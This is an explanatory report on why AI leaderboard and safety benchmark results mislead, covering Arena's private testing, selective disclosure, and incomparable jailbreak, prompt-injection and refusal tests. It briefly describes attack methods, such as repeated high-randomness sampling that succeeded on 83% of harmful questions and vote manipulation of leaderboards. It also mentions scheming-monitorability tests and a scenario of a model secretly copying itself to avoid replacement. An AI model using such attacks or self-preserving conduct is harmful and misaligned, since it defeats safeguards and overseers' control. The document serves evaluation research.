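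Sacra estimates that Design Arena, a younger competitor, had reached $60 million in annualised revenue by July 2026. Its main customers are leading AI developers, which pay for private evaluations, data on users' preferences and benchmark results on launch day. Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) reports that the data company Scale AI started its own voting leaderboard in September 2025, with voters in more than 100 countries.

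These payments buy more than a high rank, because developers also learn where their models fail and what users like. That information would be useful even if nobody published a ranking. One of Arena's investors makes this case in *Benchmarking and Advancing the Progress of All AI Models* (Senkut, Deng and colleagues), which describes the feedback as essential infrastructure for developers. However, Arena's revenue doesn't include the staff time and computing power that developers spend on improving their position. The launch-day testing Design Arena sells is closer to a marketing expense, because a result on that day is worth most to a company with something to announce.

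Arena's main customers are also the companies it ranks. It promises to evaluate every publicly released model by the same method, regardless of its own commercial interests, and Angelopoulos says that developers cannot pay to join or leave the leaderboard. Arena has a strong reason to keep that promise, because a ranking that people thought was for sale would be worth little. When Andreessen Horowitz invested in the company, Midha (2025), in *Investing in LMArena*, hoped that "Arena-tested" would become a seal of approval for AI, but listed neutrality under commercial pressure among the challenges.

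### Llama 4 and the 27 private versions

Meta made the most notorious attempt to win a high rank, before Arena had a paid product. On April 5, 2025, it released Llama 4 Maverick and announced a score of 1417 on the leaderboard, enough for second place. In the small print, Meta attributed the score to an "experimental chat version", which gave long, chatty answers with many emojis and which customers could not download. Arena tightened its rules and said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. Arena then tested the version that Meta had released, which came 32nd.

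Meta's executives denied training the models on test questions. Yann LeCun, the company's former chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the team had "fudged" the results a little by using different versions of the model for different benchmarks. The episode suggests that a good rank was worth some risk. It also damaged Meta's reputation more than an honest middling score probably would have.

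Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) revealed how much testing had come before the launch. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on Arena, and others at universities including Princeton and Stanford. They had data on 2 million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find unreleased models, they also collected about 5,800 comparisons on the site from January to March 2025 and recorded how the anonymous models identified themselves.

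They found 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from Google. Another 16 Meta models on Arena's separate image leaderboard brought Meta's total to 43. A small company, Reka, had one, and academic laboratories had none. Arena published scores only for models that the developer later released. A developer could therefore test 27 versions, release the one that voters liked best and leave the other 26 scores unpublished. Publishing favourable results and withholding the others is called selective disclosure.

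### What a developer gains by picking the best version

Choosing the highest of several scores raises the published number even when all the versions are equally good. Each version's rating is its true strength plus some error, because only a limited number of people have voted on it. If these errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 rating points, the highest rating among ten equally good versions will be, on average, 23 points (1.54 standard deviations) above their true strength. With 27 versions, the average gain is 30 points (2.0 standard deviations).

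| Versions tested | Average gain in rating | Predicted wins against an equal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 8 | 51% |
| 10 | 23 | 53% |
| 27 | 30 | 54% |
| 50 | 34 | 55% |

The last column shows the win rate against an equal model, calculated from the inflated rating with the Bradley–Terry formula. The calculated rate is 54%, but the selected version would actually win only half of those comparisons. The inflation grows slowly with the number of versions, and going from 27 to 50 adds only about four points. But near the top of a crowded leaderboard, a few points can move a model up several places.

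Singh and colleagues tried this on Arena itself. In March 2025 they submitted two copies of a small Cohere model without telling Arena they were identical. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, both of which had done well in Cohere's own tests. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

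LMArena, as Arena was then called, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped, so the difference was ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but it does not answer the criticism, because a developer who publishes only the higher score is exploiting that noise.

Arena's reply is more convincing on the size of the effect. Besides the live test, Singh and colleagues had simulated the gain from private testing. In one passage they report a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and in another, about 50 points from testing 20. If the versions' scores followed a bell curve, the first figure would require a standard deviation of 65 points and the second would require 27. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily and that the result depended on it. Arena estimates the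 gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it shrinks towards zero as new users vote.

Basic sampling theory gives a figure closer to Arena's, at least for noise alone. Against equally strong opponents and without ties, the standard deviation of a rating is roughly 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes. That is 15 points after about 540 votes and 8 after 2,000. At 2,000 votes, the best of 27 equally strong versions would gain about 16 points from luck, half the figure in the table. A gain of 30 points from luck is realistic only when the score is based on a few hundred votes.

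Versions of a model also differ in real ways, which can make the gain larger and more lasting. Arena argued that any substantial boost must come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best one is good. This defence is reasonable if "best" means most useful to customers. The experimental Llama 4 model really was better at winning votes, so more votes would not have corrected its score, but people who downloaded the released version got a different model.

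Luck inflates the top scores on fixed benchmarks too. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) applies a statistical correction to 14 such benchmarks. The correction lowers the leader's score by more than one percentage point on seven of them. On 12, several models share the leading tier because the benchmark has too few tasks to separate them. A developer whose model leads by half a point can truthfully claim the highest score but often cannot show that its model is the best.

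### Access to users' questions

Private testing also gives developers data. A developer that runs its own model for Arena sees every question users ask that model and can train the next one on them. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which others can download and run, together received 29.7%. Arena also showed some models much more often than others. A Google or OpenAI model appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while the maximum for Reka was 3.3%.

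Arena accused the researchers of undercounting open models, which it put at 40.9% of the total instead of 8.8%. Much of this disagreement is about definitions. The paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and counts open-weight models separately. Together, the two groups make up 38.6%, close to Arena's figure. Arena did not deny showing some models more often. It said it favours the best models, whoever makes them, to improve users' experience, and that the largest developers often have several of them.

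To find out how much the data could help, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model. They gave each copy the same amount of training and varied only the share of training data that came from Arena. They then compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users, with an OpenAI model as the judge.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
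|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, which the paper reports as a relative gain of 112%. Scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, fell slightly, so the training had improved the model on Arena's kind of question but not its general knowledge. Arena responded that ArenaHard is a fixed test with no human voters, and that the experiment doesn't show anything about the real leaderboard. That second claim is too strong, since rankings on ArenaHard have closely matched Arena's own. But because the two differ, the 112% can't be read as a forecast for the leaderboard. A small model with a lot of room for improvement may also gain far more than a leading one, and no one has measured how many places a leading model would gain from the same data.

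Users' questions also recur, which makes old questions more valuable. Of the questions Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January, or 9% if very similar questions are counted.

The two sides also disagreed about whether every developer had the same chance to run private tests. Singh and colleagues described the practice as an unstated policy for a few preferred companies. Arena answered that it had published its rules in March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as Arena's systems could handle. It also said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, more than it had tested for OpenAI or xAI. The researchers report only four private Cohere versions on the main leaderboard, which they submitted for their own experiments. Arena's count, however, includes image models and covers a longer period. Arena did not dispute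 the figure of 27 for Meta in its reply. The published rules weaken the charge of secrecy, but private testing still favours companies with dozens of versions to test, even if it is formally open to everyone.

Retiring models can also affect the rankings. Arena officially listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues found that it had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243. Voters' questions change over time, but a retired model's rating still depends on the older questions. In a simulation with four models, the researchers changed the mix of questions halfway through. Retiring one model at that point produced a different final order from keeping all four.

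Outsiders could also try to change the ranking. In a simulation of the leaderboard, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues (2025) found that an attacker could move a model up or down with roughly a thousand votes.

### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and set a public limit on private testing, for example three versions at a time. They also asked it to retire open and proprietary models at equal rates, show models more evenly and list all the models it had removed.

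Arena accepted some of this. It promised to mark retired models clearly and to state explicitly that all developers may test several versions. It also said it would label a score "provisional" if the developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, and keep the label until the released model had received another 2,000 votes. This should help, because if a model had 2,000 votes before release and gets 2,000 more afterwards, the combined score will keep only about half of the original gain from luck.

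LMArena did not accept the most important recommendation. In a later statement of its rules, it said that it publishes scores only for publicly available models, so that people can check the results themselves. Because the scores of unreleased versions stay private, readers still cannot tell whether a developer chose its model from two candidates or from forty. Since September 2025, LMArena has also sold private testing as part of its commercial service. Publishing every test result would now reveal what paying customers were working on, which gives the company a business reason to keep the results private.

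### Settings and footnotes

Developers have a similar choice when they run benchmarks themselves, because they decide which settings to use and which results to report. In February 2025, xAI published a chart in which Grok 3 beat an OpenAI model on a mathematics competition. xAI had Grok answer each question 64 times and submit the most common answer, but the chart left out the OpenAI model's score with the same method. OpenAI employees complained, and an xAI co-founder replied that OpenAI had published misleading charts of its own.

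Developers also choose how much computation to use. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored over 25% on FrontierMath. Epoch AI, the research institute behind the test, measured about 10% for the public version released the following April. Epoch noted that OpenAI might have used more computing power and a different set of questions, and OpenAI said that it had optimised the released model for speed and practical use. As with Llama 4, the announced score was not that of the product customers received.

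Developers are generally more open about such choices in their 2026 launches, but readers have to look for the details. OpenAI, for example, put its information about the harness behind GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in a footnote. That score may fairly describe what a customer can achieve with OpenAI's software, but it can't be fairly compared with the score of a rival model tested in the standard harness.

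Results from several attempts, such as GPT-6 Astra's on SRE-Bench, should be read with similar care. A score for four tries is useful to someone who can recognise the right answer when it appears, but a customer who leaves the model to work alone should look at the single-try score.

Effort settings can also make the advertised price a poor guide to the cost of getting the advertised score. Artificial Analysis' page for Claude Fable 5.2 gives the model's score at maximum effort. The price per token is the same at every setting, so it does not show buyers that a task can cost several times as much at maximum effort as at a lower setting.

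Excluding tasks is the hardest choice to judge. When OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 Astra with Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, it noted that it had left out nine tasks that Fable's safeguards had redirected to an older Claude model. Suppose a model solves 105 of the 191 tasks left after nine are excluded from a 200-task test. It scores 55.0%, but would score 52.5% if the nine counted as failures. If the older model would have failed most of the nine tasks OpenAI left out, the exclusion worked in Fable's favour. Leaving them out gives a cleaner comparison of the two models. But a customer who buys Fable 5.2 also gets its safeguards, and would have received the older model's answers on those tasks.

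## Why are safety results hard to compare between developers?

Developers usually report different safety tests in their system cards. Even tests with the same name, such as "jailbreaks" or "prompt injection", can use different attacks, settings and definitions of failure. Capability benchmarks have some of these problems too, but developers run many of the same ones.

### In-house tests that keep changing

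OpenAI tests for forbidden content with its Production Benchmarks, a set of difficult conversations modelled on real ones with its users. It built them around cases that its own models had handled badly. A competitor's model might have different weaknesses, so it could score well on these benchmarks without being any safer. OpenAI also scores answers against its own policy, and another developer might allow an answer that OpenAI fails.

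In the August 2026 system card for its updated *GPT-5.6* models, OpenAI warned that its policies, graders, datasets and tests all change, so scores from earlier cards that the new table did not repeat "should generally not be considered directly comparable". The older models' scores in the new table could also differ from their launch scores, because OpenAI had tested the latest version of each model. This makes it hard to track one developer's progress across cards, and even harder to compare two developers.

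OpenAI's jailbreak test changed several times in 2026. In March, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) replaced a test based on StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, with a harder one in which the attacker adapts over a whole conversation. The new test was probably more realistic, but outsiders could run StrongREJECT on any model. In August OpenAI was still revising the new test and called its results "directional rather than definitive". The September card for GPT-6 Astra lists both a static jailbreak test and the conversational one under OpenAI's heading for robustness. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the October card for two other models, lists the conversational test and a mental health benchmark, but no static jailbreak test.

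Developers also sometimes drop tests. GPT-5.4 Thinking's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5 Thinking's in two of OpenAI's tests, one on scheming and one on the use of remembered information. After reading samples, OpenAI concluded that much of the decline probably came from faulty grading. For example, the monitor sometimes flagged suspicious reasoning that a separate grader did not count as misbehaviour. OpenAI said it would leave both tests out of future system cards until it had fixed them. Leaving out a faulty test is reasonable, but both tests had given unfavourable results, and without them readers of the next card can't see whether the problem got worse.

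According to the same card, OpenAI took its prompt injection test attacks from the data it used for training, so the scores do not show how well the model handles new attacks. A developer that tested an equally robust model on unfamiliar attacks would probably report a worse score.

Results also depend on which version of the product the developer tests. In August, OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning effort, because most people use the models that way. It ran its dangerous-capability evaluations at the highest, to find the upper limit of what the models could do. Both choices make sense, but the safety scores are then weak evidence of how the models behave for customers who use the highest effort. OpenAI also left out the finished product's extra safeguards. In SecureBio's biosecurity test, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra could have scored close to 0% or exactly 100% on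 refusals, depending on whether those safeguards were on. The earlier GPT-6 Astra had refused even with the biological filters off.

### Tests that almost every model passes

Leading models refuse nearly everything on a simple list of harmful requests, and even some tests that add a jailbreak are now too easy. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) put forbidden requests inside a well-known role-play prompt and tried them on 22 models. Half of the models refused every request, so the test could not rank those models against each other. When the researchers averaged the results over three jailbreak prompts, no model had a perfect score.

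Tests on ordinary conversations have the same problem. In March, OpenAI replayed real users' conversations, with identifying details removed, and had GPT-5.4 Thinking write the last answer. OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of these answers would comply with its harassment policy. At that rate, a test of 2,000 conversations would include about one violation, far too few to tell two good models apart.

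A harder test can reveal differences between models, but its failure rate is a poor guide to everyday use. In August, GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm, yet OpenAI saw no increase in bad responses when it tried the model with real users, and said it would investigate the difference. Publishing results from harder tests can also hurt a developer commercially, because a 10% failure rate on a difficult test may look worse than a competitor's 1% on an easy one.

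### Attackers, attempts and judges

An attack success rate depends on the attacker's skill as well as the model's robustness. A tester who copies old jailbreaks from the internet will get a lower rate than a skilled person who studies each refusal and tries something new. Two developers can therefore publish very different rates for equally robust models because one hired better attackers.

Safety results also depend on the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With a 3% success rate per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is about 46%.

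| Attempts per request | Model with 1% per attempt | Model with 3% per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3% |
| 5 | 5% | 14% |
| 20 | 18% | 46% |
| 100 | 63% | 95% |

A model that fails a safety test in 1% of attempts is safer than one that fails in 3%. But if the safer model's developer reports the chance of at least one failure in 20 attempts, and the other developer reports the result for one attempt, customers will see 18% against 3% and may choose the less safe model.

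Readers can't always correct for this with the formula, because real attempts are often not independent. An average of 3% could mean that every harmful request has a 3% chance of working each time. It could also mean that 3% of the requests always work and the rest never do, in which case 20 attempts would still give 3%. Readers would need the results for each request to distinguish these cases, and developers rarely publish those.

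In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found this mistake in published research. Huang and colleagues had reported success rates of 89% and 31% for two ways of attacking one of Meta's Llama 2 models, but the first method had 392 tries per request and kept the most promising answer, while the second had only one. An attack with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries. Chouldechova and colleagues then simply asked a smaller Llama 2 model each question 50 times, at a setting that makes answers more random. This worked for 83% of the questions, compared with 88% for the best of 17 sophisticated attacks in an earlier study, although the two studies used slightly different judges.

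The judge that decides whether an answer was harmful is usually another AI model, and its mistakes affect some models more than others. Suppose attacks on two models each succeed half the time. For model A, the judge detects 76% of the successes and wrongly counts 16% of the failures as successes, so it reports a success rate of 46% (0.5 × 76% + 0.5 × 16%). For model B, it detects 90% of the successes but wrongly counts 30% of the failures, so it reports 60%. The judge is right 80% of the time for both models, yet B looks much less safe. Chouldechova and colleagues use the same rates, 46% and 60%, to show that a judge's overall accuracy is not enough to make a comparison fair. They also cite a case in which two kinds of judge often mistook a harmless habit of Anthropic's Claude 2.1 for harmful behaviour, an error that was rare with other models.

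Some of the supposedly harmful requests used to test models are not harmful. One set of 160 included a request for tips on using adult dating apps and a question about how adult websites charge for subscriptions. Chouldechova and colleagues considered only one of the set's ten requests about political activities a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, with seven borderline and two clearly acceptable. A model that answered the acceptable requests would have looked less safe.

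### Over-refusal and the choice of weights

A fair comparison must count refusals of harmless requests as well as harmful answers, and a ranking needs some way to combine the two scores. For example, if model A refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones, while model B scores 92% on both, which model ranks higher depends on how much weight each score gets.

| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Both count equally | Refusals of harmful requests count double |
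|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 99% | 80% | 89.5 | 92.7 |
| Model B | 92% | 92% | 92.0 | 92.0 |

Model B ranks first if the two scores count equally, but model A ranks first if refusing harmful requests counts more than about 1.7 times as much as the other score. A developer could therefore choose a weighting after seeing the results and truthfully report that its model came first.

The right weighting depends partly on how common harmful requests are. If 100 out of 100,000 requests are harmful, A will answer one of them and B eight, but A will refuse about 20,000 harmless requests, compared with B's 8,000. For each harmful answer it avoids, A refuses roughly 1,700 more harmless requests than B. That might be a good trade if the harmful answer would help somebody make a biological weapon, but a bad one if it would be a rude joke. In practice the number of extra refusals would probably be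 lower, because testers tend to choose harmless requests that look suspicious, and models refuse ordinary ones much less often.

Some published scores hide over-refusal almost completely. In the R-Judge test, a model labels 571 records of AI agents at work as safe or unsafe. The official score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answered "unsafe" would catch every unsafe record, and 52.7% of its warnings would be correct. Wang and colleagues calculated that this program would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly cleared 97% of the safe records but scored only 0.702. An average of the accuracy on safe and unsafe records would have given the program 0.5, the same as random guessing.

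### Do safety scores add anything to capability scores?

If more capable models were always safer, customers could use capability scores to judge safety too. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined how closely capability and safety scores are related. It combined 12 capability benchmarks into one score for each of 26 chat models, then compared the models' ranking on that score with their rankings on various safety benchmarks. The measure was rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another.

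About half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. The correlation was 0.82 for a test of moral knowledge and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. A developer could raise either score by training a larger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, which the researchers call "safetywashing". On other tests, more capable models did worse, flattering users more (−0.67) and resisting three kinds of jailbreak slightly less well (−0.28 to −0.43).

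Wang and colleagues asked a similar question about AI agents in July 2026, with up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. They measured capability with MMLU and GPQA. On R-Judge, the correlation between safety and capability depended on the scoring rule. For the same models and answers, average accuracy on safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, but accuracy on safe records alone had a correlation of only 0.16.

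| | Ren and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 26 chat models, from very small to large | Up to 22 from 2024–25, and 41 for some tests |
| Capability measure | 12 benchmarks combined | MMLU and GPQA |
| Closely tied to capability | Moral knowledge (0.82), misconceptions (0.81) | Telling safe from unsafe records (0.71 with MMLU, 0.49 with GPQA) |
| Weakly or negatively related | Resisting jailbreaks (−0.28 to −0.43), not flattering users (−0.67) | Resisting jailbreaks (0.08 with 21 models, 0.34 with 41) |
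| Main limits | Older models, and a low correlation does not make a test good | One run per model, no direct measure of skill as an agent, exploratory analysis |

Both studies suggest that tests of what a model knows or recognises mostly give the same information as its capability score, while tests of how it behaves under attack add new information. The wide range of models in the 2024 study probably strengthened its correlations. This year's leading models differ much less in capability, so capability scores are likely to be an even poorer guide to safety for a customer choosing between them.

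Later tests also found weak links between capability and safe behaviour. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured how prone models are to dangerous behaviour when acting as agents, and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and Arena ratings. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models apply human rights to people's actual lives, covers 15 models, including more recent ones. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest capability score but was barely better at avoiding harm than Kimi K2.6, which scored 1.06 points lower on capability. Claude Opus 4.8 was more capable than Claude Sonnet 4.6 but scored slightly lower on harm avoidance.

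Safety seems to depend on the developer too. Wang and colleagues found that models with similar capability scores differed in safety from one developer to another. After adjusting for capability, they found that the developer accounted for roughly a third of the remaining variation in a safety ranking based on blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and more than half in the jailbreak ranking. These shares are rough because they had only a few models from each developer, but a customer could not have predicted the differences from a capability table.

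A model can also rank high on one safety test and low on another. The median correlation between the benchmarks in the audit was only 0.22 across the 18 models with results on all three main safety tests. Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B came first of the 18 on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task a model completes. It came second to last at resisting prompt injection, and on R-Judge it called 96% of the safe records unsafe. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a weak model can score well partly because it is unable to complete the task. *DeepSight* (2026) similarly found, across 14 models, that a lead on one safety benchmark did not carry over to others.

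Launch tables often compare fewer than seven models, and comparisons of so few can be especially misleading. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between AgentHarm scores and accuracy on R-Judge's safe records in their first seven models, which looked like a strong trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, positive or negative.

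### What safety benchmarks leave out

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, January 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only for known problems with predetermined triggers, such as a fixed list of jailbreaks. A good score on those may be little evidence of how a model handles a new kind of failure. 79% of the benchmarks relied mainly on pass or fail rates, which count a mildly offensive answer and a dangerous one as the same failure. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels.

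Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests a model answers by how common such requests are in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku refused similar shares of harmful requests about self-harm (97.8%) and hateful requests (95.1%), but by their estimates of how often people make such requests, it would answer one about self-harm in about 90,000 conversations and a hateful one in about 15,000. This correction is useful for common harms but much less so for a rare disaster such as a biological attack, where nobody has a reliable estimate of the frequency and the severity matters most.

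They also argue that safety tests involve value judgements in a way that capability tests do not. GPT-5 is plainly more capable than GPT-2, but someone could reasonably call it less safe, because GPT-2 could never have given useful help with a weapon. This slightly overstates the difference, since votes on Arena and grades for office work also depend on judgement. Still, two people who disagree about whether a model should discuss a drug or a political campaign will disagree about its safety score even if they accept every measurement.

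Two developers may both report a result as "alignment" when one gave its model a questionnaire and the other observed what agents did. Many safety tests are questionnaires, which describe a situation and ask the model what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, give the example of a model that learns it will be replaced tomorrow and has a chance to copy itself secretly. A questionnaire states these facts in a few sentences and offers a choice. An agent at work would have to piece them together from emails, files and colleagues' messages, some of them irrelevant, and it could act without anyone asking the question. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young conclude that good answers are weak evidence of good behaviour, though they accept that their own evidence is preliminary.

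People who build safety benchmarks have noticed many of these problems. *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), published in November, reports interviews with five of them. One, who had worked on mental health, said even psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counted as harm, despite training sessions and several rounds of labelling. Another saw such disagreement as a fact about safety that a good benchmark should record. The interviewees worried that published questions would end up in models' training data, and one gave each of his datasets an expiry date for that reason. He updated his benchmark regularly, but the other four had never updated theirs and had no plans to.

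The participants who worked in industry said they evaluated products with internal tests, users' feedback and attacks by their own staff, not published benchmarks. One said published safety benchmarks were often part of a public relations campaign. Five people recruited mainly through the researchers' own contacts can't be assumed to represent the whole field, but their accounts fit what OpenAI's cards show about its tests. Developers can change internal tests quickly as new problems appear, which makes the tests more useful to them but harder for others to compare.

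### Capability benchmarks have similar faults

Capability benchmarks also saturate, leak into training data and depend on the version and settings tested, as with Llama 4 and ARC-AGI-3. Developers still use them to sell models, which suggests that customers do not need flawless measurements and that measurement flaws alone do not keep safety results out of advertising.

Unlike safety tests, capability tests mostly agree with one another. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) combines many benchmarks into a single capability measure. Although three of the benchmarks had saturated, the measure had a correlation of 0.93 with a separate index from the research institute Epoch AI across 504 models, and 0.70 with Arena's rankings across 69 models. Some of the agreement with Epoch's index may come from shared benchmarks. Still, a customer who averages a dozen flawed capability tests would probably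 get much the same result with a different dozen. The median correlation between safety tests is 0.22, so their average depends heavily on which tests are included.

That is a good reason to distrust a single overall safety score, but a weaker reason to leave safety out of comparison tables. Tests of different risks need not agree, but tests of the same risk can agree quite well. In the audit by Wang and colleagues, AgentHarm and the jailbreak test both measured whether models comply with harmful requests, and their correlation was 0.72 after adjusting for capability, although with 19 models the plausible range was 0.17 to 0.97. A developer could therefore make a narrow claim, such as better resistance to a particular set of jailbreaks, and run the same test on its competitors' models with the same number of attempts. OpenAI did something similar with its computer-use test at the GPT-6 Astra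 launch, but not with its other five alignment results. Measurement problems alone are unlikely to explain all five omissions.

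## Why does competition not lead developers to advertise safety results?

Competition should push developers to advertise safety results despite the measurement problems that make this harder, but the market for AI models meets few of the conditions under which this pressure reliably leads to disclosure. A developer whose model fails less often than its rivals' would like to tell customers, who would presumably like to know. In 1981 two economists showed that, under those conditions, this pressure leads nearly every seller to reveal its quality, good or bad.

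### Why silence should not pay

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller of closed boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, and the seller may keep quiet about the number but may not lie. If the seller promises at least six apples, the box must contain exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. A seller who promises nothing presumably has an empty box. Buyers therefore assume the worst quality consistent with the seller's statement, so the seller does best by telling them everything.

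Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result with a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but cannot misreport them. He called the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism". Economists call the process unravelling, because each seller who discloses makes the others' silence look worse.

The result was a surprise at the time because George Akerlof had argued in 1970 that buyers who cannot tell good used cars from bad ones ("lemons") will offer only an average price. Owners of good cars keep them, so average quality falls, and the price falls with it. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* presents unravelling as an answer to Akerlof. As long as the law against fraud keeps sellers truthful, those with good products can set themselves apart.

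Suppose five developers sell models with failure rates of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10% on a safety test, and buyers will pay one unit more for each percentage point of expected failure they avoid. If no developer publishes its rate, buyers expect the average, 6%, from each. The developer with the 2% model can then charge 4 units more by publishing its rate. The average for the four silent developers is now 7%, so the one with the 4% model gains 3 units by publishing too. The same reasoning then applies to the 6% and 8% models in turn. Only the developer with the 10% model has no reason to publish, and by then buyers can work out its rate.

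| Developer's failure rate | Rate buyers expect while it is silent | Gain from publishing | Gain if only a quarter of buyers care |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 4 | 1 |
| 4% | 7% | 3 | 0.75 |
| 6% | 8% | 2 | 0.5 |
| 8% | 9% | 1 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 10% | 0 | 0 |

A modest publishing cost is enough to stop this. If publishing costs 2.5 units, the two best developers still gain from it but the third does not, and buyers treat the three silent models as if each failed 8% of the time. How many developers publish also depends on what buyers expect. If buyers already assumed that a silent developer's model failed either 8% or 10% of the time, the third developer would gain 3 units, more than the 2.5-unit cost, and would publish as well. But if only a quarter of buyers care about the failure rate, no developer publishes. Even if those buyers assumed that silent models had the worst rate, 10%, the best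 developer would gain only 2 units, less than the cost.

A developer that has already put a safety result in its system card can add it to the launch table with almost no extra work. If something deters the developer from doing so, it must therefore be an indirect effect, such as the risk of putting off customers or helping critics.

### How people interpret silence

Unravelling depends on buyers being suspicious of sellers who say nothing, but people are often less suspicious than the theory requires. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) tested this with 324 people. In each round, a sender received a secret number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to reveal it, and a receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more for higher guesses, and receivers earned more for accurate ones. In theory, every sender with a 2 or more should reveal their number.

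About 95% of senders with a 4 or 5 disclosed it, but most of those with a 2 did not. Silence earned them more than disclosure would have, because receivers overestimated the hidden numbers. Participants reached the theoretical result only when they learned the true number after every round. A summary, given late in the session, of how often senders had disclosed each number was not enough. The pattern is similar in ordinary markets. Jin and colleagues note that most restaurants do not post their hygiene grades unless the law requires it, and that universities often publicise only the rankings in which they do well.

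AI customers get much less feedback than the participants did. A company that has signed a contract is not told the supplier's unpublished jailbreak rate. The receivers also knew that every sender had a number to reveal, while a customer often does not know which tests a developer has run. Milgrom's result requires a buyer who can detect that the salesman is withholding information. OpenAI explained why it was dropping two monitoring tests from its system cards, but another developer could drop a test because of a bad result without telling anyone.

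A developer can also avoid bad news by not running the test. Jin and colleagues cite theoretical work on sellers who do this so that nobody can later demand the result. They also cite a theory that a seller might withhold even a good result because, after publishing it, the seller would have to explain leaving out a worse one later. That could matter to companies that launch several models a year, but the theory is not based on observations of AI developers.

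### Buyers cannot check safety for themselves

Grossman's argument applies to claims that buyers can easily verify, such as the weight of a diamond. He contrasts these with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which a patient can hardly check because "best" is so vague. OpenAI's description of GPT-6 Astra as the world's "most intelligent and aligned" model is closer to the doctor's claim.

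Safety is largely a credence good, meaning that the buyer cannot judge its quality even after using the product. *Three Ceilings* (2026) credits the term to Darby and Karni, who introduced it in 1973. Car repair is an example, since a driver often cannot tell whether the old part needed replacing. Some AI failures are easier to notice. A lawyer who looks up a court case that a model invented will find that it does not exist, but will not learn whether the same model would help a stranger write malware.

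Customers have difficulty judging rare failures from experience, even when the failures affect them directly. Suppose one model leaks confidential data in 1 of every 10,000 tasks and another in 1 of every 1,000. After 500 tasks each, about 95% of the first model's customers and 61% of the second's will have had no leak. Most of the second model's customers will therefore have no complaint, even though it leaks ten times as often.

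Published results could fill this gap if customers trusted them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework". They write that public information rarely gives the exact conditions of a test or reveals whether a developer softened or withheld negative findings. These researchers want developers to submit to more outside testing, and some of them work for organisations that test models. But their point about the limits of public information fits the changing in-house tests in OpenAI's system cards.

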